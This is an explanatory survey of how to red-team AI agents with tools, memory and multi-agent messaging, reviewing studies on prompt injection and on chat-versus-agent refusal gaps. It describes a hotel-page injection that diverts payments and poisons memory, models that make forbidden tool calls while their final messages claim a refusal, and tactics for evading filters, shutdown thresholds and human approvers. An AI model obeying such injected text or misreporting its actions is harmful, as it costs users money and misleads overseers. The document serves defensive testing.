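# Testing AI agents with access to their tools, memory and messages between agents

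## What an AI agent system consists of, and what a chat test reaches

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, running a program or paying a bill. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and some hand part of their work to other agents. An agent system consists of the model, this software, the notes and any other agents involved. Its owner may ask a red team, a group of people sometimes helped by other models, to attack the system to find its weaknesses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use "red teaming" broadly, for adversarial testing, jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and related ways of probing a system for undesirable behaviour. They note that the success figures from such work most commonly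 come from people or models that send prompts and judge the replies.

An agent offers an attacker more ways in than that. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants red teams to test full workflows and the dependencies between agents as well as the model on its own. Testers disagree about how much of the system a red team needs to see and change to do this. A team might work through the chat window, use the finished product as an outsider would, or have access to the tool definitions, memory settings and message formats.

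### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The model takes in a context, mostly text, and produces an output. The harness is ordinary software around the model that builds the context, runs the tools and feeds back the results. Some engineers call the harness a scaffold. Others, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), use "scaffold" only for what exists before the run starts, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, but this distinction tends not to hold because the harness keeps rebuilding those contents during the run.

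Suppose a company gives its staff a travel assistant. The assistant can search an employee's email, open web pages, save facts to long-term memory and call a payment tool. It passes reservations to a separate booking agent. An employee types a request for a hotel near Tuesday's client meeting in Lisbon.

The harness first assembles a prompt. It starts with the system instructions, where the developers have set out the travel policy and the spending limit. Then come the tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a schema of the tool's parameters (amount, currency and payee for the payment tool). The harness then adds whatever it has retrieved from memory as relevant, such as the employee's preference for quiet rooms, and finally the conversation, which ends with the new request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same assembly in Codex, OpenAI's coding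 agent. In Codex, each input message also has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call. Here it returns a call to the email search, with "Lisbon" and a date as arguments. The call is only text, so no search has happened yet. The harness checks the call against any permissions the developers have set, runs the search, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. On this second pass, the model can read the emails and request a hotel's web page. On later passes, it may send a message to the booking agent, call the payment tool and save the address of the client's office to memory. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the employee without calling another tool.

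Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, between one typed request and one reply. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after each tool result whether the accumulated context has passed a threshold and, if it has, compacts it before the next call. The model then works from a condensed version, even if the employee's screen still shows the whole conversation.

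### Who can write into the prompt

By the time the travel assistant pays for a room, its prompt contains text written by many parties. The company may get some of the assistant's tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call external tools. The booking agent may belong to another firm and exchange messages using a standard such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents advertise skills and delegate tasks to one another.

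| What enters the prompt | Who normally writes it | Who else could write there |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The company's developers | Anyone who can alter the developers' files |
| Tool definitions | The developers and outside tool suppliers | A dishonest supplier, or an intruder on a supplier's server |
| Retrieved memory | The assistant, in earlier sessions | Anyone whose text the assistant read and saved |
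| The request | The employee | Someone using the employee's account |
| Emails | Colleagues, clients, hotels | Anyone who knows the address |
| Web pages | Hotels and airlines | Reviewers, advertisers, owners of lookalike sites |
| The booking agent's replies | The booking agent | Its operator, or anyone whose text that agent has read |
| Payment results | The payment provider | A merchant whose reference text appears in the result |

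All of these passages reach the model through one channel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many security weaknesses in applications built on language models to this shared channel, because it lets an attacker put instructions where the system expects data. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. Role labels like those Codex uses indicate how much weight a passage should carry, but they don't prevent the model from following an instruction in an email.

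Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions, as an employee might who wants the assistant to forget the spending limit. In the indirect form, the instructions are in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The two forms differ mainly in who the attacker is. According to Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) in *Agentic AI Security*, the user attacks the system in a direct injection, while the attacker in an indirect one is whoever owns or supplies the third-party content. In the indirect case, the employee is a victim and has typed nothing unusual. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) already covered indirect prompt injection as a way to compromise real applications built around language models.

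### What a chat tester sends and sees

A tester may have only the chat window that an employee would use. She can ask for a first-class flight that the policy forbids, claim to be the head of finance, spread a forbidden request over twenty innocent-looking messages, or try to make the assistant recite its system instructions. She can also open a second session to check whether it recalls something from the first. She will learn from the replies what the assistant refuses, what it can be talked into promising, and some of what it remembers. These findings are valid, and a direct injection often needs only the chat window.

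The tester can also paste the text of a hostile email into the chat, but the model then receives it as part of a user's message. In the attack she wants to imitate, the model itself would request the text and receive it as the result of a tool call, at a different point in the prompt and under a different label. Pasting the email therefore tests a similar but different situation, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the model behaves the same way in both.

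She sees even less of the results. Suppose a hotel's web page tells AI assistants to send deposits to another account and to remember that account for future stays. The assistant reads the page, reserves the room through the booking agent, pays the deposit to the attacker and saves the account number to memory. It then replies that the room is booked, ten minutes' walk from the client and within the limit. All of this may be true, but the diverted payment shows only in the payee argument of one tool call and in the company's bank balance. The false account number stays in memory for the next trip to Lisbon. If the assistant also sent the employee's passport details to the booking agent, it did so in a message she never sees.

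A tester who relies on the agent's reply can also record a harm that never happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may say it has booked a flight, when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a travel assistant could say it has wired 5,000 euros to a stranger when the payment tool rejected the call. Asking the assistant what it did only produces more text from the same model. Bolin, who builds such systems, writes that because an agent's tool calls can change its surroundings, its output "is not limited to the assistant message".

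The reason for a refusal is also hard to tell from the chat window. If the assistant declines to pay an unknown account, the model may have judged the request suspicious, a filter may have caught it, or the payment tool may accept only approved payees. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) objects to testing by inputs and outputs alone, partly because this obscures which subsystems a system contains and does not let an auditor study a filter separately from the rest. The difference matters to the travel company because a list of approved payees would still work if the company switched models, but the new model might be less cautious.

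### Trace, outcome and attack success rate

Two kinds of record fill these gaps. A trace, which Anthropic also calls a transcript, records each step of a run: the model calls, the tool calls with their arguments, the reads and writes of memory, and the messages between agents. The outcome, in Anthropic's usage, is the state of the environment when the run ends. For the travel assistant, that means the reservations that exist, the money that has moved and the contents of memory. A trace can show why a payment went to the wrong account, and the outcome establishes whether it did. Neither is automatically complete. The harness logs the trace, and if another firm runs the booking agent, that agent's part of the trace is on the other firm's servers.

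In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) count the task, the tool interfaces and the initial state of the environment as part of the input to an agent test. Testing the travel assistant with an empty mailbox and no memories is therefore a different test from testing it with three years of correspondence, even if the tester types the same words.

The usual summary of a series of attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. Studies differ in what counts as an attempt and in who or what judges success. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection against agents that use tools, pairs legitimate user tasks with attackers' goals. In its travel suite, for example, a user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and the attacker wants a reservation at the most expensive hotel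 in Paris. The targeted attack success rate is the fraction of these pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. A fixed program checks this, mainly by inspecting the environment after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program rather than a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that the meaning of "attack success rate" shifts between studies and even within a single study, depending, for instance, on whether the researchers score one response per prompt or sample many and keep the most harmful. If an injection works on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries will succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both 10 per cent and 65 per cent would be accurate success rates for the same assistant. Readers can therefore tell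 little about how safe a system is from a rate without its unit (per message, per run, per pair of tasks, or per attacker with a given number of tries).

### Four kinds of access

The tester above has chat access, meaning she can type messages and read replies. Product access lets her use the finished assistant as any outsider could, which includes planting content for it to read. She can send an email to the employee's inbox, or put up a hotel page and wait for the assistant to visit it. She may see some effects, such as a document forwarded to her mailbox or a payment into her account, but she has no access to the assistant's internals.

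With architectural access, she can read the prompts, tool definitions, permissions, memory, messages and traces, and can change them in a test copy of the system. For example, she can check whether the payment tool accepts any payee. She can start a test with a false account number already in memory, without first having to get the assistant to store it, or change one reply from the booking agent and trace the effects through each later call. Model-internals access means access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) or activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt), or the ability to retrain it.

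Architectural access does not include access to the model's weights. A company that rents its model from a provider can inspect every part of its travel assistant except the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes this as the most common position in practice. It gives the hypothetical example of an assistant at a financial advice firm that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare logs, prompts, stored documents and traces, and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The provider can inspect the model and check whether somebody poisoned the data used to fine-tune it. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from them, with less confidence.

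Examining the weights does not reveal the system's architecture either. The same model, with identical weights, can serve a coding tool, a travel assistant and a plain chatbot. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness as the part that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop. Someone who had only the travel assistant's weights could not tell whether the assistant is able to spend money.

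The older "box" terms blur this distinction. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, grey-box access means access to a deployed system's prompts, logs, tool-call traces and configuration, but not its weights, which is close to architectural access. For Casper and colleagues, it means a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term in much the same way. Source code is also classified inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes it in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it, with documentation and deployment details, in a separate category they call outside-the-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that real access is often patchier than these labels suggest: an investigator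 may have the logs without the system prompts, or the weights without the training data. When a red team reports "grey-box access" to an agent, readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether the team read all of the agent's tool calls or none.

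## Four views on how agents should be tested

How much access a red team needs depends partly on where its members expect dangerous behaviour to come from. Those who expect it to come from the model would test the model and not the harness. A second group would attack the finished product as a stranger could. A third would inspect the tool definitions, memory and messages for faults. A fourth doubts that attacks can ever prove an agent safe, so it would put fixed limits around the model and have testers check those limits. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form. Two of the fullest arguments about access, both from 2024, concern AI systems in general and take some work to apply to agents.

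### Testing the model

Suppose the travel company replaces its payment tool, rewrites the system instructions and adds a calendar. The model still contains whatever knowledge of passport forgery it had before, and whether it refuses to help with forgery still depends largely on its training. Casper and colleagues describe how models acquire harmful knowledge from the internet text in their training data. Developers try to suppress this knowledge through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, but a jailbreak or a little more fine-tuning can bring it back. A tester looking for such knowledge has good reason to test the model directly, since the travel assistant's tool definitions wouldn't reveal it.

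Testing models also saves effort. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. They point out that evaluators could therefore concentrate on a handful of models. One thorough test would be useful to buyers of many products, who could compare models by the same measure. Harnesses change quickly by comparison. Of the 30 agents, 24 came out or received major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. A test of one company's harness may be out of date after the company's next release.

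Testing a model can involve more than chatting with it. In *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues use "threat snapshots", which model an attack at the point where it reaches the language model inside an agent, for instance when a poisoned document has entered the prompt. They crowdsourced attacks and used them to compare models. A model's size did not correlate with its security, which would have been hard to establish by comparing products, because their harnesses also differ.

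Bazinska and colleagues warn that the model is only one component of an agent's security. A snapshot can show what a poisoned document does once the model has read it, but not how likely the harness is to retrieve that document. The chance that a payment is diverted is the chance that the document reaches the prompt, times the chance that the model then follows its instructions, times the chance that the payment tool carries out the call. If the model follows the instructions one time in five, a harness that retrieves the document in half of all runs and pays any payee will lose money in 10 per cent of runs (0.5 × 0.2 × 1). A harness that pays only approved payees loses nothing to the same attacker, although the model's score is the same. Staufer and colleagues see a risk that regulators and buyers who have only documents about the model will be falsely reassured.

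### Testing the finished product from outside

Testing from outside measures what an attacker could achieve against the whole assistant, with its filters, permissions and tools in place. A thief who wants the travel company's money gains nothing from an injection that fools the model but fails at the payment tool, and a crude trick that works is as useful to him as a subtle one.

Cen and Alur argue for this kind of evidence in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They ask what an auditor could learn from a system's training data, its training procedure, its "skeleton" (the type of model and how its components fit together, without the learned weights) or the trained model itself. The same data, procedure or skeleton can produce models that behave very differently, so they conclude that only access to the trained model gives firm evidence about the system people will use. The weakest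 form of that access is black-box access, where the auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs, which they liken to crash-testing a car.

Black-box audits can test a system before its release and in situations that have not yet come up. If a developer replaces the system's internals, the same audit still applies as long as the types of input and output stay the same, which makes it possible to standardise audits across products. Cen and Alur consider black-box evidence faithful to a system's actual behaviour. Recruiters who know that someone is auditing their hiring could misreport their preferences, whereas an auditor can query a hiring algorithm repeatedly and see what it does. Black-box audits also cost less than deeper ones and expose fewer trade secrets.

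These advantages are somewhat smaller for an agent. Cen and Alur's running example is a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, which take in an application and output a score or recommendation. The travel assistant takes in emails, web pages and another agent's messages, and its outputs include payments. A tester with only the chat window controls one of the inputs and sees none of the payments. The equivalent of a crash test therefore requires at least product access and some way to observe what the agent did. Adding a tool may also add new types of input and output, which the old audit doesn't cover. The test is also faithful only to the conditions under which it was run, such as what the mailbox and memory contained.

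Cen and Alur themselves call black-box access a minimum that will not be sufficient in every context. Auditors cannot learn from it what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which also shows how little a clean result can prove. Let f be the system and g(f) a measure of how far it breaks a requirement, so that f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For worst-case harm, g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, where ℓ is the harm done on input x, the maximum is taken over a chosen set of inputs, and η is the most harm the auditor will tolerate.

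An auditor who presumes compliance has to find a violation. If she finds none, the presumption stands but is not confirmed, because a test of this kind can only reject its starting hypothesis. The developer therefore gains by disclosing little. If the auditor instead presumes a violation, the developer has to supply evidence of compliance and so has a reason to open up the system. An agent's possible inputs include every email and web page that anyone might write, so a tester working from outside can never be sure that she has seen the worst case.

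### Testing with the architecture open

Casper and colleagues also begin their criticism of black-box audits with the number of possible inputs. Suppose a tester prepares only twenty versions each of the employee's request, an email, a hotel page, a stored memory and a reply from the booking agent. These make 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations, which would take about six years to test at a minute each, so testers have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting failures that typical test sets miss, such as backdoors (behaviours planted in a model that appear only on a certain trigger). A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

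Auditors also can't easily tell from a model's outputs why it failed. Asking the model doesn't help much, since the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. An auditor who has only failing examples can recommend little more than training the model on them, which may not fix the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with access to the weights could compute how to change an input to make a failure more likely, or fine-tune the model to bring out knowledge that its developers had suppressed. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written by people, or with their guidance, are among the most effective attacks on language models.

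Much of this evidence concerns the model's internals, and architectural access provides neither weights nor activations. A red team that reads the travel assistant's tool definitions cannot compute attacks from them. The argument about components applies better to architectural access, because a tester who can run the filter, the model and the payment tool separately can trace a failure to one of them. Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access also applies better, since source code, deployment details and internal evaluation findings help auditors design tests and look where the developers have not.

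The case for letting testers see inside agents depends on three more claims. The first is that agents have serious weaknesses outside the model that an outsider is unlikely to find, such as a payment tool with an undocumented parameter that skips approval. The second is that some failures arise between components that work properly on their own. The third is that testers who can see the architecture find more problems, or worse ones, than they would from outside in the same time. Casper and colleagues compare ways of testing models, so their evidence does not settle any of these claims.

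Testers would also need a working copy of the system. Cen and Alur think a skeleton gives perhaps the most interpretable view of an AI system and can expose discrepancies between a company's claims and its product, but cannot establish how the system behaves. A tester with full architectural access does not have this limitation, because she can read the payment tool's schema and then run the assistant to see what the model does with it.

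Most of the support so far for the claim about failures between components is advice to testers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends mapping how agents interact with people, their surroundings and one another, because some vulnerabilities emerge only from those interactions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a red team has to evaluate whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can together cause harm.

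The most detailed instructions are in the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which the Cloud Security Alliance wrote with the OWASP AI Exchange, a community project on AI security. The guide, whose lead author is Ken Huang, leaves the testing of models in isolation to a separate guide. Its tests cover twelve categories of threat, including control hijacking, memory manipulation, exploitation of several agents at once, and attacks through suppliers. One test checks whether instructions from one MCP server can change how the agent works with another. In another, the tester gives the agent a task that needs elevated permissions, tries to use them for something unrelated, and then verifies that the agent gave them up when the task ended. Someone testing only through chat could attempt the misuse, but would need to read the permission settings to confirm that the permissions had lapsed.

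Huang and his contributors include chat in their testing, and many of their sample attacks are messages that a tester would type, such as a claim to hold an auditor's role. They caution that some of their methods are emerging practices rather than established standards. The guide explains how to look for weaknesses but doesn't measure how many more a team would find by following it.

A year later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined whether PyRIT, Microsoft's popular open-source toolkit for automated red teaming, could carry out such tests. PyRIT sends prompts to a target, has the replies scored and logs the exchange. In its more elaborate modes, an attacking model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. The paper concluded that PyRIT tests "model-mediated behaviors" and does not execute or control real agents. Any memory, role or permission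 in a PyRIT test is simulated in the prompt text.

Their memory-poisoning script, for example, sends a GPT-4 model a prompt saying that an administrator had earlier instructed it to delete the system logs, and the model is supposed to reject the claim. The test doesn't change any stored memory, so an agent might pass it and still act on a false entry that its harness had retrieved from its own memory, where the text arrives with a different label. For tool misuse, the Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT could test what a model writes about using tools but could not observe the calls themselves. PyRIT also does not support tests of coordination between agents. The assessors put its support for prompt-level tests of agents at 80 per cent and for system-level validation at 40 per cent, figures that look more like expert ratings than measurements.

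*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contradicts part of this. It says PyRIT can score tool calls as well as text. The two accounts may be compatible, because the Alliance's assessors say users could extend PyRIT with data from the agent's own monitoring. Either way, a vendor's statement that it "red-teamed the agent with PyRIT" does not show whether any tool ran during the test.

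### Relying on limits outside the model

Attackers choose their own inputs, and giving testers more access does not change that. If a red team runs 1,000 attacks on the travel assistant and all of them fail, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. That figure assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but an attacker has good reason to try something else and needs to succeed only once. Casper and colleagues note that testers cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system from a finite number of queries without further assumptions. They hope that a better understanding of models' internal computations will eventually support stronger assurances, but describe thorough analysis at scale as an open challenge.

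*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a more immediate measure, which is to build agents so that untrusted text the model has read cannot trigger any consequential action. It then matters much less whether a hostile hotel page fools the model. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both they and their defences depend on current language models.

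Testers then have less to check. Nobody can try every email that might fool a model, but an engineer can read the function that compares a payee with a list of forty approved names, and can test it with names that are not on the list. The Alliance's guide includes such checks, for example giving an agent minimal permissions for one task and then trying to reach resources beyond them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a separate phase of red teaming for controls, in which testers try to get an encoded attack past an input filter, keep their activity just below the level that triggers a shutdown, or deceive the person who approves actions.

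Some of those controls are weaker than others. A filter that relies on a language model can be fooled much as the agent can, and so can a tired employee who approves payments. Even a firm limit covers only what its designers thought of. The list of approved payees would not stop the assistant from paying the right hotel ten times the deposit, or from sending passport details to the booking agent. Limits also make agents less useful. Agents built on the design patterns could not perform arbitrary tasks, even according to the paper that proposes them. In practice, testing under this view usually requires architectural access too, since a tester has to know where a limit applies and which actions bypass it.

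### What developers disclose

Public records give little basis for choosing between these views. Staufer and colleagues compiled their index from public information and correspondence with developers as of 31 December 2025, and did not test the agents themselves. They looked for eight kinds of information about each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries were blank.

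| Disclosure among the 30 indexed agents | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |

A system card is a developer's published account of a system's capabilities, risks and test results. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Staufer and colleagues count four in their main findings, but in a case study they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a dedicated card.) The three agents with documented third-party testing were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex.

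A blank entry means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, and developers may well test more than they publish. The developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments on their entries. Still, judging by the figures, developers seem more willing to invite attacks from outside than to publish their own results. In 2025, outside security researchers reported several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, for which the index records no agent-specific safety evaluation or third-party testing.

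Opening an agent's architecture to testers is harder when several firms own parts of it. HubSpot lets businesses build agents on its platform using OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model, so neither could show a red team the whole system. But the developers of seven of the 30 agents publish the code for their agent's framework or harness. Anyone can read that code, though not the prompts, permissions and memories that a particular customer has added.

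### Where the views part

How agents should be tested depends largely on whether behaviour in chat predicts behaviour with tools. If a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation also refuses to carry it out through a payment tool, buyers would learn most of what they need to know from inexpensive tests of the model. If such models often carry out the request anyway, a good score in chat could mislead buyers.

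A related disagreement concerns tool definitions, stored memories and messages between agents, which are hidden from the chat window. It is an empirical question how often these contain serious weaknesses that neither a chat tester nor an ordinary outsider would find. Such weaknesses matter more when components can fail in combination. If a memory store and a payment tool each pass their own tests but together let an attacker divert money, testing components separately is not enough, and a limit on one component may fail to contain the other.

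Even if such weaknesses are common, an outsider with a few more weeks might find the same ones as a team that had read the source code. The best way to judge how much access helps is to give teams different levels of access to the same system and compare what they find. But Cen and Alur warn that overly broad access can undermine a company's competitive position or help bad actors exploit its system. Casper and colleagues answer that secure facilities and confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees.

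## Does behaviour in chat predict behaviour with tools?

The most direct test is to give a model the same harmful request twice, once in chat and once with tools that could carry it out. Early studies that did this found a wide gap between the two. Kumar and colleagues (2025) built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that control a web browser. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), GPT-4o went along with 12 per cent of the undisguised requests in chat and 74 per cent when it had a browser. Combining several attacks raised the agent's figure to 100 per cent, but 12 and 74 per cent are the fairer comparison because the higher figure also reflects the effect of the attacks.

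*AgentHarm* (2024) compared refusals in chat and with tools, using a jailbreak template, which is text that an attacker wraps around a request. GPT-4o refused 31.8 per cent of the tasks in chat and 9.1 per cent as an agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7 per cent and 29.5 per cent. The paper suggests that refusal training may have concentrated on chat and sometimes fails to carry over to agents. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

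### Matched requests

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models behaved in chat and with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had one version for chat and another for a model with five tools from the same field, such as one for placing trades or one for changing a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it left out a required authorisation.

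| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. It shows that refusals in chat carried over to tools only partly. If they had carried over fully, the models would have made almost no unsafe calls on requests they had refused. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on requests it had refused in chat as on the rest. Qwen refused three-quarters of the requests in chat but made unsafe calls on 52 per cent of those requests, not far below its 62 per cent for the rest.

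Some models looked safer with tools than in chat. Mistral failed to refuse 57 per cent of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 35 per cent, and Gemma and Command R show the same pattern. But a model that makes no call hasn't necessarily refused. Command R called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Its low rate of unsafe calls therefore reflects its infrequent use of tools more than good judgement.

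The design has two weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues classified each request by a single chat run, so the model might have answered some of the "refused" requests on a second try. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, while the chat versions mentioned none. But in four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present, which suggests that the gap is not just an artefact of the design. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

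Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, partly addressed the problem of wording by including requests that stated only a goal and named no tool. All six frontier models they tested, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in the final message. This happened in 219 runs even when the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised. A tester who read only the final message would have recorded each of these runs as a refusal. Depending on the model, the share of runs without a forbidden call differed by 21 to 57 percentage points between system prompts, so two companies using the same model with different prompts could get quite different results.

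### Moving a chat attack into an agent

Those studies mostly used plain requests or ready-made jailbreaks. A red team refines an attack until it succeeds, and may want to know whether an attack developed in chat will also work in the product. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap* (a different paper with nearly the same title), tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They set it to low reasoning effort, which is cheaper to run but may weaken its refusals.

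The researchers drew 50 harmful objectives at random from HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote an attack and revised it in response to the model's replies, for up to four iterations. It also rated the outputs for harmfulness, and only the maximum score of 10 counted as a success. The attacks succeeded on 15 of the 38 objectives, or 39.47 per cent. Nine of the successful prompts relied on role play and six on a claim of authority.

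Wicaksono and colleagues built a sales analyst for an online shop out of six agents. A main agent talked to the user, a manager wrote reports, and four specialists worked under the manager with tools for running code, searching the web and consulting a knowledge base. Four ordinary user queries produced a trace, which the researchers' observation tool, AgentSeer, divided into 29 actions. Each action was one call to the model, together with the model's full prompt. The researchers could therefore add an attack to the end of any of the 29 prompts and see how the model responded at that point. Adding attacks this way requires access to the system's architecture.

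They first replayed the 15 prompts that had worked in chat. On average, the prompts succeeded 57 per cent of the time when they arrived as a human message, 42 per cent as a message from the model itself and 40 per cent as a tool result. Success rates for individual actions ranged from 13 to 87 per cent. Some of that spread is probably chance, because each action's score seems to come from only 15 prompts (the reported scores are multiples of one-fifteenth). If every action had a true success rate of 50 per cent and the prompts succeeded or failed independently, 29 such scores would typically still range from about 27 to 73 per cent.

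Some of the 43 per cent of chat attacks that failed against the agent might also have failed on a second try in chat, so the figure may overstate how much the agent resisted. The paper reports no such repeat. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed 62 successful attack sequences on other models, each against the model it had originally fooled, and the sequences worked again in only 67.2 per cent of trials. The two papers used different models and attacks, so the difference between their figures means little. Still, a good part of the fall from 100 to 57 per cent could have come from repeating the prompts, even in chat.

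### Vulnerabilities that exist only in the agent

Wicaksono and colleagues then took 15 of the 23 objectives that the chat attacks had failed to achieve and tried them inside the agent. This time the attacking model could see the context of each action and had five iterations per action. It achieved an average of 46 per cent of the objectives at actions that ended in a tool call and 37 per cent at other actions. They conclude that some vulnerabilities are "agentic-only", meaning that they appear in the agent but not when the model is on its own.

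Comparing chat with an agent can mislead if the agent test includes more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 3 per cent in both settings, four attempts in chat will produce at least one success about 11 per cent of the time. Five attempts at each of 29 actions in the agent make 145 attempts, which will produce at least one success about 99 per cent of the time. Most objectives would therefore look invulnerable in chat and vulnerable in the agent, even though each attempt was equally likely to succeed in both.

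The averages of 46 and 37 per cent need a further explanation. They describe five attempts at a single action, and if each attempt had a 3 per cent chance, at least one of the five would succeed only 14 per cent of the time. The choice of objectives could explain the higher averages. If all 38 objectives were equally hard, breaking 39.47 per cent of them in four attempts would imply a chance of about 12 per cent per attempt. The 23 unbroken objectives would then be those on which the attacker had been unlucky, and five new attempts at each in the same chat window would break about 47 per cent of them.

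When researchers select the cases with the most extreme results on a noisy test and test them again, the new results tend to be closer to average. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects the paper's two experiments in opposite directions. Prompts chosen because they had worked in chat were likely to succeed less often on the next test, wherever it took place. Objectives chosen because attempts to achieve them in chat had failed were likely to be achieved more often.

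Some objectives are surely harder than others, and the hard ones would be overrepresented among those that survived the first round. A second round in chat would therefore have broken fewer than 47 per cent, perhaps far fewer. The paper reports no second round, so the actual figure is unknown. A fair control would attack the same 15 objectives again in chat, with as many attempts as in the agent. Without that control, the experiment is consistent with vulnerabilities that exist only in the agent, but does not establish them.

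The attacks were also unstable. Successful prompts lost 50 to 80 per cent of their effect on average when the researchers reinserted them at the same actions. At one action, success fell from 67 to 20 per cent on a single retry. This kind of loss is expected, because a search that keeps whatever works will collect some prompts that succeeded by luck.

The comparison between actions with and without tool calls doesn't have the same problem, because both groups had the same objectives and the same number of attempts. The paper describes the difference as 24 per cent higher vulnerability, which is the relative increase from 37 to 46 per cent, or nine percentage points. Handing work to another agent gave some of the highest rates, up to 67 per cent, followed by running code at 51 per cent. But one handover, to the order analyst, had a rate of only 27 per cent, and the paper misleadingly presents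 it as an example of knowledge retrieval. The judge scored harmful text throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker could have misused the shop's tools. Wicaksono and colleagues acknowledge that a single sales assistant may not represent other agents.

### When attempts are not independent

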